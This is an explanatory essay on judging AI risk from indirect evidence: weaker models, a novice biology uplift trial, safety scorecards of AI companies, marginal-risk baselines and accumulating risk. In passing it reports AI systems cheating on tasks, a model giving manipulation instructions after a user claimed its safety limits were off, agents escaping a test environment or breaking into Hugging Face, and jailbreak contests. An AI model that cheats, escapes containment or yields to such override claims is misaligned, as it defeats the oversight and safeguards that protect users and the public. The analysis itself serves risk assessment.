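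The same inequality applies to systems that differ only in how many people use them. If one of Birch's 50,000 users suffers a particular harm, the same rate among Alder's billion users would mean 20,000 cases. Because this estimate rests on one case, the expected number could be anywhere from about 500 to 110,000, but it is clearly not zero. Even if none of Birch's users suffers the harm, Alder could still cause tens of thousands of cases.

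It is possible to put numbers on the difference. Suppose Alder's developer starts out 50% sure that Alder would give a novice dangerous help. A study looks for such help and finds none. Studies of this kind miss real help 20% of the time, and when there is no help to find, they correctly report none 90% of the time. If the study tested Alder itself, the chance that Alder gives dangerous help falls to:

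(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 18%

Suppose the study tested an older model, and its result has only a 30% chance of carrying over to Alder. If it doesn't carry over, the study is 90% likely to find nothing whether Alder is dangerous or not. The chance of finding nothing when Alder is dangerous is then 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9, or 69%, compared with 90% when Alder is harmless. The developer's belief that Alder is dangerous falls only to 0.69 ÷ (0.69 + 0.9), or about 43%.

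A positive result from the same study would have a much larger effect. It would have a 31% chance if Alder is dangerous and a 10% chance if Alder is harmless, so the developer's belief that Alder is dangerous would rise to 0.31 ÷ 0.41, or about 76%. The results for other chances of carrying over are as follows.

| Chance that the result carries over | Belief after a null result | Belief after a positive result |
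|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18% | 89% |
| 80% | 27% | 87% |
| 50% | 38% | 82% |
| 30% | 43% | 76% |
| 10% | 48% | 63% |

The 30% figure can naturally be read to mean that if Alder is dangerous, there is a 30% chance that the older model was already dangerous, and that if Alder is harmless, the older model was harmless too. On that reading, a better study of the older model barely helps. Even a perfect study that found nothing would leave the developer 41% sure that Alder is dangerous (0.7 ÷ 1.7), because it would prove only that the older model was harmless. A decent study of Alder could lower that figure further, but more studies of the older model could not.

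A null result from an old model should lower the developer's belief in a risk only slightly, because the study was likely to find nothing whether or not the risk was real. A positive result should raise that belief much more. This difference does not bias the assessment. Before the study, the developer should expect a null result about 80% of the time, so on average the frequent small decreases exactly balance the rare large increases.

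### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published a null result of this kind in February 2026, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They tested whether AI models help beginners with the laboratory work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked without an instructor or written procedures, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

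The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

The same calculation can use those figures, along with a 50% prior belief that AI doubles the odds and a 5% chance that the trial would report an effect when there is none. The null result then lowers the belief to about 40% for the models in the trial. For a newer model, with a 30% chance that the result carries over, the belief falls only to 47%. This slightly understates the trial's evidence against an effect, because it ignores that the group with AI did a little worse. The main result is still weak evidence, even about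 the models that Hong and colleagues tested.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers chose to pool all five tasks in the study to get more out of the data. The pooled analysis suggests that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chance of success, though the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others.

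The signs of modest help probably carry over to the models of late 2026, which are more than a year newer, because a newer model is unlikely to be worse at explaining how to grow cells. The upper end of the interval does not carry over, because it shows only that an effect above 2.62 was unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models, and later models could have a larger effect. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

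The reasons for the participants' failures are more useful than the success rates. Some obstacles came from the models, which frequently got DNA sequences and materials wrong. Newer models may well have fixed this, and the researchers mention a specialised biology system that already makes far fewer such errors. Other obstacles were physical, such as keeping cells free of contamination and judging by eye whether they were healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it showed them what to do with their hands. The physical obstacles should last longer, although a model that could watch through a camera and correct mistakes might reduce them.

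Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, and both sets of figures were far too high. At the rates the trial found, a study would need well over 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Scoring each step costs less than recruiting that many people and would show progress by people who never finish.

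### Larger models do not always behave better

Results from a weaker model probably understate a stronger model's dangerous abilities, but assessors often cannot tell whether such results overstate or understate its propensities.

*SSP-Bench* (2026) tested four sizes of Google's Gemma-3 model and found that the two larger ones gave unsafe answers more often. The share of unsafe answers was 6.2% at 1 billion parameters, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. In one test, a user claimed to have switched off all safety limits and asked how to exploit a teammate's fear of letting the team down. The smallest model refused, while the largest gave a strong disclaimer and then detailed instructions for manipulating the teammate, including what to say.

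*aiXamine* (2026) compared sizes within three model families, also including Gemma-3, and found nearly the opposite. Safety generally improved with size up to about 4 billion parameters and then levelled off. Studies of the same model family can therefore report nearly opposite trends, presumably because they use different questions and scoring methods. Before extending a trend from small models to Alder, a developer should check whether it holds on a different test.

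An apparent improvement in safety can also be a by-product of greater skill. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) reports tests of how well models plan actions in the physical world. Across 18 open models, larger models were much better at producing workable plans, but "safety intention", a measure of how safely the models constructed their plans, stayed between 38% and 57% regardless of size. The share of plans that were both workable and safe still rose with size, because more of the plans worked.

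Suppose a small model's plans work 40% of the time, a larger model's plans work 80% of the time, and half of each model's working plans are safe. The share of all plans that are workable and safe doubles from 20% to 40%, but so does the share that are workable and dangerous. A report that gave only the first figure would make the larger model look safer than it is.

Trends can also reverse between generations. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, in Google's Gemini models. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model, with an average score of 1.94 to Flash's 1.71. In generation 3.0, Pro was slightly less sycophantic, at 1.46 to Flash's 1.53. An assessor who relied on the generation 2.5 results would have wrongly expected Pro to be the more sycophantic model in generation 3.0. The researchers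 suggest that Google may have changed its training methods, but they could not confirm this.

The experiment with performance targets also supports this. The larger Qwen3.6 model often behaved better than the smaller one, but with OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the larger one behaved unsafely in 12.5% of cases where the smaller one had been safe. The researchers' explanation is that a more capable model more effectively pursues whichever consideration dominates its plan, whether that is hitting the target or obeying the rule. *SafeRBench* (2025) similarly reports that, among models that reason before they answer, larger ones were generally more aware of risks, but past some point extra size could undo this by making them help too readily.

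Most of these models are small enough for researchers to download and study, so the evidence on how behaviour changes with size also comes from weaker systems. In the aiXamine comparisons, the safety training that followed a model's initial training mattered more than its size. This still suggests that Birch's good behaviour is better evidence about Alder if both went through the same safety training than if they only have a similar number of parameters.

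### How far behind is a weaker model?

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates the gap in hacking ability between the best closed models and two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The institute found that the two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

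How far open models lag behind the frontier depends on the test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February. In a 32-step network attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the network attack it fell short of a model released seven months earlier that had not been at the frontier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer exercises of that kind. It also thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune the set-up to them.

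An estimate like this lets people reuse evidence about a frontier model that has since been overtaken to judge what has just become available to everybody. If Opus 4.6 could carry out some attack in February, a criminal could probably download a model with similar hacking skills by June and run it without the company's filters or monitoring. Defenders who studied the February results would have had about four months to prepare.

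The gap is less useful for inferring a closed model's abilities from an open model's. Academics often study open models because they can inspect and modify them, and a dangerous ability they find probably exists in the best closed models too. If they find nothing, their result describes roughly where the frontier was 4 to 7 months earlier. Abilities can change a lot in that time. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI says its estimate does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps and should not be applied to other abilities. For example, an open model four months behind in hacking could be a year behind in biology, or not behind at all.

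### How medicine grades indirect evidence

Doctors face a similar problem when they treat a child with a drug tested only on adults. Many medical panels use a system called GRADE to rate their certainty in the evidence behind a recommendation, from high to very low. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) explains how to rate evidence that doesn't quite match the question. A panel first writes down the people, treatment, comparison and outcome it cares about. It then looks for differences between these and the available studies, and judges how likely each difference is to change the size of the effect. If a substantial change is likely, the panel lowers its rating by one level, or sometimes by two.

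Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody treatments reduced Covid-19 deaths, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Then the omicron variant emerged, with changes to the part of the virus that the antibodies attach to. Nobody had run trials against omicron, but the antibodies worked much less well against it in laboratory tests. The original trials were still as well conducted as before, but they had tested the treatments against earlier variants. The organization's panel therefore decided that they had become very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the treatments.

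Some differences do not weaken a conclusion. In trials comparing two drugs for kidney cancer, patients whose disease got worse on the older drug could switch to the newer one or a similar treatment, which should have made the two groups' results more alike. The newer drug still did better, and its advantage would only have been greater without the switching, so Guyatt and colleagues see no reason to lower their rating of the evidence. Similarly, a weak AI model is less likely to produce a dangerous result, so an assessor need not discount such a result because the model is weak.

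Panels using GRADE must also decide whose question they are answering. A trial in Norway, Poland and Sweden invited people to have a colonoscopy and found that the invitation reduced bowel cancer by 18%, although many people never went. For Norwegians who did go, the researchers estimated a reduction of 45%. The lower figure is more useful to a government considering a screening programme, and the higher one to a patient deciding whether to attend. Hong and colleagues measured the effect of giving novices access to AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Their result is close to what a regulator needs to know about ordinary members of the public, but less relevant to a determined group that would learn to use a model well. However, participants who used the models more were not clearly better at growing cells, so greater use alone may not have changed the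 result much.

An evaluator can turn GRADE's four elements into questions about an AI study, and add a question about the direction of the error.

| Question | Hong and colleagues' trial, applied to a late-2026 model |
|---|---|
| Are the people in the study like those who might misuse the new system? | Mostly undergraduates working alone; a trained team might get more out of a model |
| Does the new system have abilities, tools or safeguards that the old one lacked? | The trial used mid-2025 models without tools for automating laboratory work |
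| What could people do without the new system? | The comparison group had only the internet; novices can now also use older AI models |
| Did the study measure the harm itself or a stand-in for it? | Success at separate tasks, with the laboratory and materials supplied |
| Would each difference make the real risk higher or lower? | A better model could give more help; having to find materials and equipment would make the work harder |

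In medicine, differences between the people studied and the people treated seldom matter much, because a drug's relative effect is usually similar in different groups. The most trouble comes from measuring a substitute for the outcome of interest. A drug may improve bone density without preventing fractures, just as a model may score well on virology questions without helping anyone in a laboratory.

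AI evaluators also have to worry much more than medical reviewers about whether the thing being tested has changed. A drug is still the same substance five years after its trial, but Alder and Birch are different systems even if the company sells both under one name. The closest medical parallel is probably a device that manufacturers keep redesigning, such as a glucose monitor. Guideline panels for diabetes technology have tried both excluding studies of obsolete monitors and including them with a lower rating.

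### Incidents in similar models

The Code, by Samwald and colleagues, makes some indirect evidence compulsory. A company listing its model's risks must take into account serious incidents and near misses involving similar models. A near miss is a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not, such as an agent that reaches a hospital's network and stops before it changes anything. If a near miss involving a similar model seriously undermines a company's reasons for accepting the risk, the company may also have to reopen its own report to the AI Office.

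The duty is sensibly one-sided. A company may have to do more work after an accident with a similar model, but no rule lets it skip an assessment merely because similar models have had no accidents. The closest to such a rule is the exception that lets models already on sale in July 2025 serve as references.

The definition of a similar model covers models that the company assumes to have "materially similar" capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, the tools and access a model has). Suppose Birch's agents escape from a test environment. Alder's developer might say that Birch is much weaker than Alder and therefore not similar. Read literally, the definition would support this, and the duty would not apply where the warning is strongest, since an environment that could not contain Birch is even less likely to contain Alder.

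The company would have trouble defending that position. The Code separately tells companies to gather information not tied to any particular model, and suggests databases of past incidents as a source. It also says people should interpret its measures in light of their purpose of assessing and reducing risk. A better rule would state outright that an incident in a weaker model counts whenever its cause could also be present in the stronger one.

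For each risk with capability tiers, the Code also requires a company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain its assumptions. Extrapolating from weaker models is reasonable here, because the company can use the estimate to plan its safeguards without treating it as proof that the next model is safe. For example, if it expects a model to cross a threshold in six to twelve months, it knows when the safeguards have to be ready.

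### If evaluators discount every old study

Developers could fairly complain that these standards leave them with no usable evidence. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025, with GPT-5 available to participants for only the last two weeks, and published in February 2026. Any careful laboratory trial will take months. If evaluators discount each trial as soon as a new model appears, companies may stop paying for trials and rely on quick benchmarks, which are worse evidence of what people can do in a laboratory.

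A discounted study still provides some evidence. Guyatt and colleagues criticise guideline panels that claim to have no evidence about a treatment for children when they have trials in adults. They argue that even evidence of very low certainty is better than none. In the worked example, the old study still lowers the developer's belief from 50% to 43%. Some of an old study's findings also have little to do with the model. Hong and colleagues found that about 7% of novices could complete the core tasks with only the internet, and that figure will still be a useful starting point for tests of newer models.

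A developer can also give an old study more weight by running a quick test on both models. For example, the mid-2025 models often gave participants the wrong DNA sequences. The developer could give Alder the same requests in a matter of days, without recruiting novices. If Alder makes the same mistakes and does no better on other relevant tests, the chance that the old result applies to Alder might rise from 30% to 80%. The trial's null result would then lower the developer's belief from 50% to about 42%, instead of 47%. The gain is small because the trial could easily have missed real help. With a study as sensitive as the one in the worked example, the belief would fall to 27% instead of 43%. If Alder gets the sequences right, the chance that the old result applies might fall to 10%, and the developer would learn almost nothing from the old trial about whether Alder is safe.

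A company can act on the quick test without waiting for a new trial. The Covid-19 panel withdrew its support for the antibodies on laboratory evidence alone, because waiting for new trials would have meant giving patients treatments that probably no longer worked. If Alder corrects the mistakes that held novices back in 2025, its developer can strengthen its biology filters while recruiting people for a new trial.

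## Comparing developers, and judging a release against its rivals

Customers, investors and regulators will also compare Alder's developer with its rivals, however carefully it weighs the evidence about Alder. They will make two comparisons, which can give different results. Some will ask whether the company manages risk as well as its rivals do. Others will ask whether releasing Alder makes the world more dangerous than the rivals' systems have already made it.

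### Rating promises, companies and models

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, marked the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, took their criteria from a risk management framework that draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance, and each area counts for a quarter of the total. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher gave the initial marks for governance and another for the other three areas, and two colleagues then checked the marks for consistency.

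Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, had the lowest, 8%, and the median was 18%. The "peer ceiling" is the score a company would get if it matched the best mark that any company earned on each criterion. If one company scores 80% and 20% on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 20% and 60%, their averages are 50% and 40%, but the ceiling is 70%. For the real policies the ceiling was 54%, three times the median, so most companies could score far higher by copying what others have already promised.

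The marks are low partly because the policies are vague. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on quantitative thresholds, usually because they used terms such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". The Frontier Model Forum, however, says its members' policies set "clear thresholds" at which a company may pause.

These marks are for promises, which companies don't always keep. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released its model Grok 4 without a report on them. A careful company that publishes little would score badly, while a company could score well even if it set its thresholds too high to catch anything. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the policy of G42, the Emirati company that came third with 24%.

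The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they promise. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The evidence came from company documents, benchmark scores, news reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute then averaged the grades.

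Five companies appear in both studies.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, share of marks | Future of Life Institute, score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 |

The main disagreement is over Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta credit for spelling out how catastrophes could happen and how it would monitor models after release, and marked Google DeepMind down for phrases that left decisions to its discretion. But a company with a better policy can easily have worse practices, and the institute's experts could also consider the two companies' testing and research, where Google DeepMind did better.

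Small differences in the institute's scores mean little. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is so close to a grade boundary that the report gives the company a C in its summary table and a C+ in the text. Some indicators also have little to do with how well a company assesses risk. A company can lose marks for not answering the institute's survey, or for not endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree it is safe.

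Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* rates models instead of companies. By December 2026 it had reports on 78 models. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests and keep the questions private. The company also runs public contests in which people try to get past models' safeguards. An attack seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of working on a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released the same week. Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on ordinary tasks, and Neon in 8%.

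OpenAI says the purpose of a comparison is to find out how different models perform under equivalent conditions, and a common set of tests is a good way to do that. But a model's rank shows little about how safe it is. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 76% chance of at least one success against Astra and a 99.7% chance against Neon, so the fourfold gap on a single attempt would shrink to about 1.3-fold. In Gray Swan's November contest, only 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model. Participants made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, so if they spread them evenly, more than 600 attempts succeeded even against that model.

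Outsiders also have to trust Gray Swan to some extent, because they cannot see the private questions. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises evaluations to the same developers whose models the company ranks. This is a reason for someone else to repeat some of the tests, though it doesn't show that the rankings are biased.

### Should developers behind the frontier meet the same criteria?

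Cohere's 8% could mean that the company is careless, or that many of the criteria have little to do with its models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that Cohere's and NVIDIA's policies emphasise risks in particular fields of use rather than only catastrophes. Cohere also leaves out the risk that a model will act autonomously or copy itself, arguing that research on this lacks mature methods. It would have a better case if it could show that its models are too weak to do either, but that is not the reason it gives.

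Somebody who wanted to defend Cohere's low score could argue for comparing like with like:

1. People compare developers' practices to find out whether each developer does enough about the risks its systems pose.
2. Those risks depend largely on the systems' capability and reach.
3. Developers whose systems differ greatly in capability and reach therefore need to do different amounts.
4. If raters mark them all by the same criteria, they penalise some developers for omitting unnecessary work, and flatter frontier developers for doing more than companies that need to do little.
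5. Raters should therefore compare practices mainly among developers of similar capability and reach.

The second premise is right as long as raters count everything a developer has built. A company's public models may be a year behind the frontier while its staff use a much stronger one. Raters also have to count models that people have already downloaded, because nobody can recall those copies. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the Future of Life Institute chose companies for its index, but the institute kept it in because of the company's continuing investment in advanced AI. The downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models were another good reason to include it.

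The first premise is too narrow, because people also compare practices to find better ones, and a small developer may have the best. Stelling and colleagues gave the highest mark on 16 of their 65 criteria to a company outside the five they consider leaders in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A rater who looked only at those five would have missed NVIDIA's promise of regular safety drills to prepare staff for an emergency, and G42's promise of yearly external audits of whether it follows its policy.

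This evidence is weaker than it looks. Seven of the twelve companies are outside the leading five, and these seven supplied more than half of the policies but only a quarter of the top marks. The researchers also suggest that companies with less capable models may promise more because they face less pressure to follow through. A company can easily promise strict precautions for a level of capability it never expects to reach. But an idea can still be good even if the company that proposed it never had to use it, and a frontier developer could adopt it and find out whether it works.

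Comparing like with like could also give frontier developers an excuse. If Alder is far ahead of every other system, its developer can claim to have no peers, and will then rank first because it is compared with no one else. Comparing several companies may not solve the problem. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies it assessed had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review, so raters who compared the companies only with each other would not mark any of them down for this. The institute avoids the problem by applying absolute standards to every company, whatever its size. Stelling and colleagues also use absolute standards, with criteria that come partly from outside AI.

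Developers may say it is unfair to hold them to standards nobody in the industry meets, a defence that is stronger for analysing risk than for governance. Analysing risk includes deciding how much risk to accept and measuring whether a model exceeds it. The peer ceiling for this was only 39%, and Stelling and colleagues think that good methods may not exist yet. For governance, the ceiling was 75% and the median only 20%. Banks and airlines have had board risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so a developer can fairly be expected to have them even if no other company has a comparable AI model.

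### How good a method is, and how much a system needs

Comparing like with like makes sense when deciding how much assessment a system needs, because whether a company needs to run a trial at all depends on what its model can do. But the same standard for methods applies to every company, since a trial with a comparison group is better evidence than a trial without one.

Suppose Birch fails elementary chemistry questions even after thorough elicitation, and its developer runs no laboratory trial. Alder answers expert questions, and its developer runs a well-designed trial with only twenty novices. A simple checklist would credit only Alder's developer for running a trial, even though Birch's developer has done everything this risk requires and Alder's trial is too small to detect anything but a very large effect.

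A better scorecard would have two entries for each practice. One would rate the method on the same scale for every developer. The other would record whether the developer did enough of it, given its system's capability and reach. Birch's developer would get a good mark for its chemistry test and a note that it needed nothing more. Alder's developer would get a good mark for the trial's design and a bad one for its size.

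A developer that wants lighter treatment still has to show that its system is weak or little used, so it needs good capability tests and good elicitation, even if it turns out to need no other tests. Some practices hardly depend on capability. For example, an employee who reports that a company has falsified its test results needs protection from retaliation whether the model is Alder or Birch.

### Marginal risk

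When they decide whether to release a particular system, many companies now consider its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing systems and tools:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls this relative approach sensible in general, because absolute (total) risk is usually harder to measure. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar difficulty for organisations that replace an existing process with an AI system. A bank may not know for years which of its loans were mistakes, so it cannot calculate the error rate of either its old procedure or the new system. It can still look at the cases where the two disagree.

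Marginal risk also measures what a developer's choice would change. If criminals can already do something just as easily with free software, a model that refuses to help them prevents no crime and may turn away honest people who ask similar questions. For this reason, the earlier calculation about hospitals compared the company's limit with only the losses that the model added.

It is hard to decide what "without the release" means. GovAI's list of baselines includes human performance, the models available in some earlier year and the company's own previous model. A company can also use its competitors' current models, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose a rival has already released a model called Cedar, which helps hackers exactly as much as Alder would. As before, 300 gangs each make ten attempts a year, and each attempt has a 0.4% chance of success without AI and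 1% with it. If its developer releases Alder without filters, every gang will use it, and 30 attacks a year will succeed.

| World without Alder | Successful attacks per year | Attacks Alder adds |
|---|---|---|
| No gang uses AI | 12 | 18 |
| 60 gangs use Cedar | 15.6 | 14.4 |
| All 300 gangs use Cedar | 30 | 0 |

In the second row, Cedar is just as capable as Alder and already on the market, but Alder still adds 14.4 attacks a year because most gangs don't use Cedar. Cedar may be expensive or hard to set up, or its developer may vet customers. A company that says "a comparable model is already available" has compared what the models can do, but not who uses them or could easily do so. To claim that its own release adds no risk, it needs evidence that the people it is worried about already use the other model or easily could.

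Developers don't always say which baseline they use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It also reviews companies' safety policies and finds them inconsistent on this point. A reader who reads that Alder "adds little risk" therefore cannot tell whether AI makes little difference to hospital attacks or whether Cedar had already caused most of the increase in risk.

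### When safeguards depend on competitors

Several companies' policies let them relax their safeguards in response to a competitor's actions. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, if another company developed a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic would regard its own addition to the risk as small and "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", according to Stelling and colleagues. Anthropic also promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and to press the US government to regulate.

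In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with one that dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute described the new position as a "consideration" of a pause that depends on competitors. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic published its reasons at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with unexplained changes by xAI and Google DeepMind.

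OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar clause, which says OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

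Other companies' policies include the comparison with rivals in the decision. Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy allows it to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when it decides on a release. The previous version did not mention this. In the version of Meta's policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, the threshold for stopping applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Read literally, the threshold would not apply to a model if another model could enable the same catastrophe.

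The companies have a serious reason for these clauses. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum worries that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. The developer might lose customers, money and influence to them, and the danger would remain.

But the clauses also tie each company's standards to its rivals'. If one company weakens its safeguards, the others may treat that as their new baseline. OpenAI's conditions limit this by requiring its safeguards to stay above the rival's level, but that is a weak limit if the rival has none. The company also judges for itself whether the rival's system is as dangerous as its own, even though it would save money by saying yes and often has no more access to the system than an ordinary customer.

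The Code requires a safe reference model to have an acceptable risk, whereas a competitor clause takes effect only when the competitor has released something dangerous.

Such clauses are part of a wider retreat. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's report suggests that voluntary safety commitments have begun to erode before governments have replaced them with anything durable.

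### A baseline that moves

The Frontier Model Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, published in November 2026, shows how a baseline can change without anyone deliberately lowering it. The draft rates methods of getting past an AI model's safeguards against cyber-attacks, so that companies can decide which to deal with first. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the framework's four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure how serious a jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely people are to use it. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

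Capability gain matters most, and the forum measures it against what attackers can already do. A jailbreak scores 0 if it gives them nothing beyond existing models and tools, and 3 if it makes the model about as capable in an attack as it would be without safeguards. A jailbreak that completely unlocks a weak model seems to qualify for both scores. Presumably it should score 0, since the scoring is meant to find jailbreaks that give attackers something new.

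As the available tools improve, the standard for a high score rises. Suppose a jailbreak in 2026 scores 3 because it lets people carry out an attack that they couldn't carry out with any public tool. If a free model can do the same by 2028, an identical jailbreak will score 0, the bottom of the scale, even though the safeguards are no better and hospitals may be under attack more often.

A moving baseline makes sense for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, since those that give attackers something new should take priority. The forum also stresses that a score of 0 does not make a jailbreak harmless and that companies should still handle it through their ordinary policies. Anthropic's early draft of its own severity scale, published in July, also used a moving baseline.

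The same scores would be a misleading record of progress. If a company reported that its average jailbreak score had fallen from 2.5 to 0.5 in two years, readers might think its safeguards had improved, when other tools had become more dangerous. Economists have a similar problem with prices, so they also report them in the money of a fixed year. Companies could rate each jailbreak against both today's tools and those of 2026. The score against 2026 tools would become less useful for setting priorities, but it would show whether the safeguards had changed.

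### Ten small risks

Suppose ten companies each release a model that adds an independent 1% chance of a disaster, and each considers 1% acceptable. The chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

Every company has kept within its limit, but the total risk is nearly ten times what any of them would accept. Unlike the drift through a chain of references, this can happen even if no model is more capable than the last. Much smaller risks also add up over many releases. If each of the 78 models in Gray Swan's tracker added an independent 0.1% chance, the total would be about 7.5%.

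The total depends heavily on whether the risks are independent. Suppose instead that the only danger is one terrorist group, which has a 1% chance of succeeding with the help of any of the ten models and gains nothing from using more than one. The first release adds 1% and the other nine add nothing, so the total stays at 1%. Marginal risk gives the right answer here, because the tenth company makes no difference provided that the group can get hold of one of the other nine models.

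Accidents are different because each time a company trains a model that might escape its control, it adds a new chance of something going wrong, even if another company's model is equally dangerous. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI could not have excused it by saying that another company's agents could have done the same. A company can therefore sometimes use its rivals' models to argue that it adds little risk of misuse, but that argument is much weaker for loss of control.

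One way to deal with accumulating risk is to set a limit on the total and divide it among releases. To keep the chance of disaster from ten independent releases below 1%, each would have to stay below about 0.1%. A company can't set this limit alone, because it doesn't know how many others will release models or how risky those models will be. The Code requires a company to consider its own model's risks together, but not to add those of its competitors' models. The AI Office receives reports from all the companies and could try to add up the risks, but it would first need estimates in a common form, which the Code doesn't require.

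### If only one company refuses

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the idea of marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It compares an AI developer to a biology laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, or about 11% over a year. The existence of other laboratories with equally poor security would not reduce that risk.

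The usual objection to refusing alone is that it may change nothing, because somebody else will build the system anyway. *marginal risk is bs* answers that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter on the post disagrees and offers a deliberately simple model. In it, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. Each has a 10% chance of making its system safe enough not to, and the first system built determines the outcome.

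With three developers, the chance that at least one builds such a system is 1 − 0.2^3, or 99.2%. The first such system has a 90% chance of being unsafe, so the chance of disaster is about 89.3%. If one developer drops out, the chance that somebody builds the system falls to 96% and the chance of disaster to 86.4%. One developer's refusal reduces the risk by 2.9 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. On these assumptions the commenter is right, and the author's estimate of a third to a tenth is too high.

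But the three developers cannot use the model as an excuse. Each adds only 2.9 points, and together these contributions come to less than 9 points, yet the entire 89% risk would disappear if all three stopped. A rule that holds each company responsible only for its marginal risk therefore leaves nobody responsible for most of the danger. And 2.9 points is small only by comparison with 89, since no sensible limit would allow a company to add a 2.9% chance of killing everyone.

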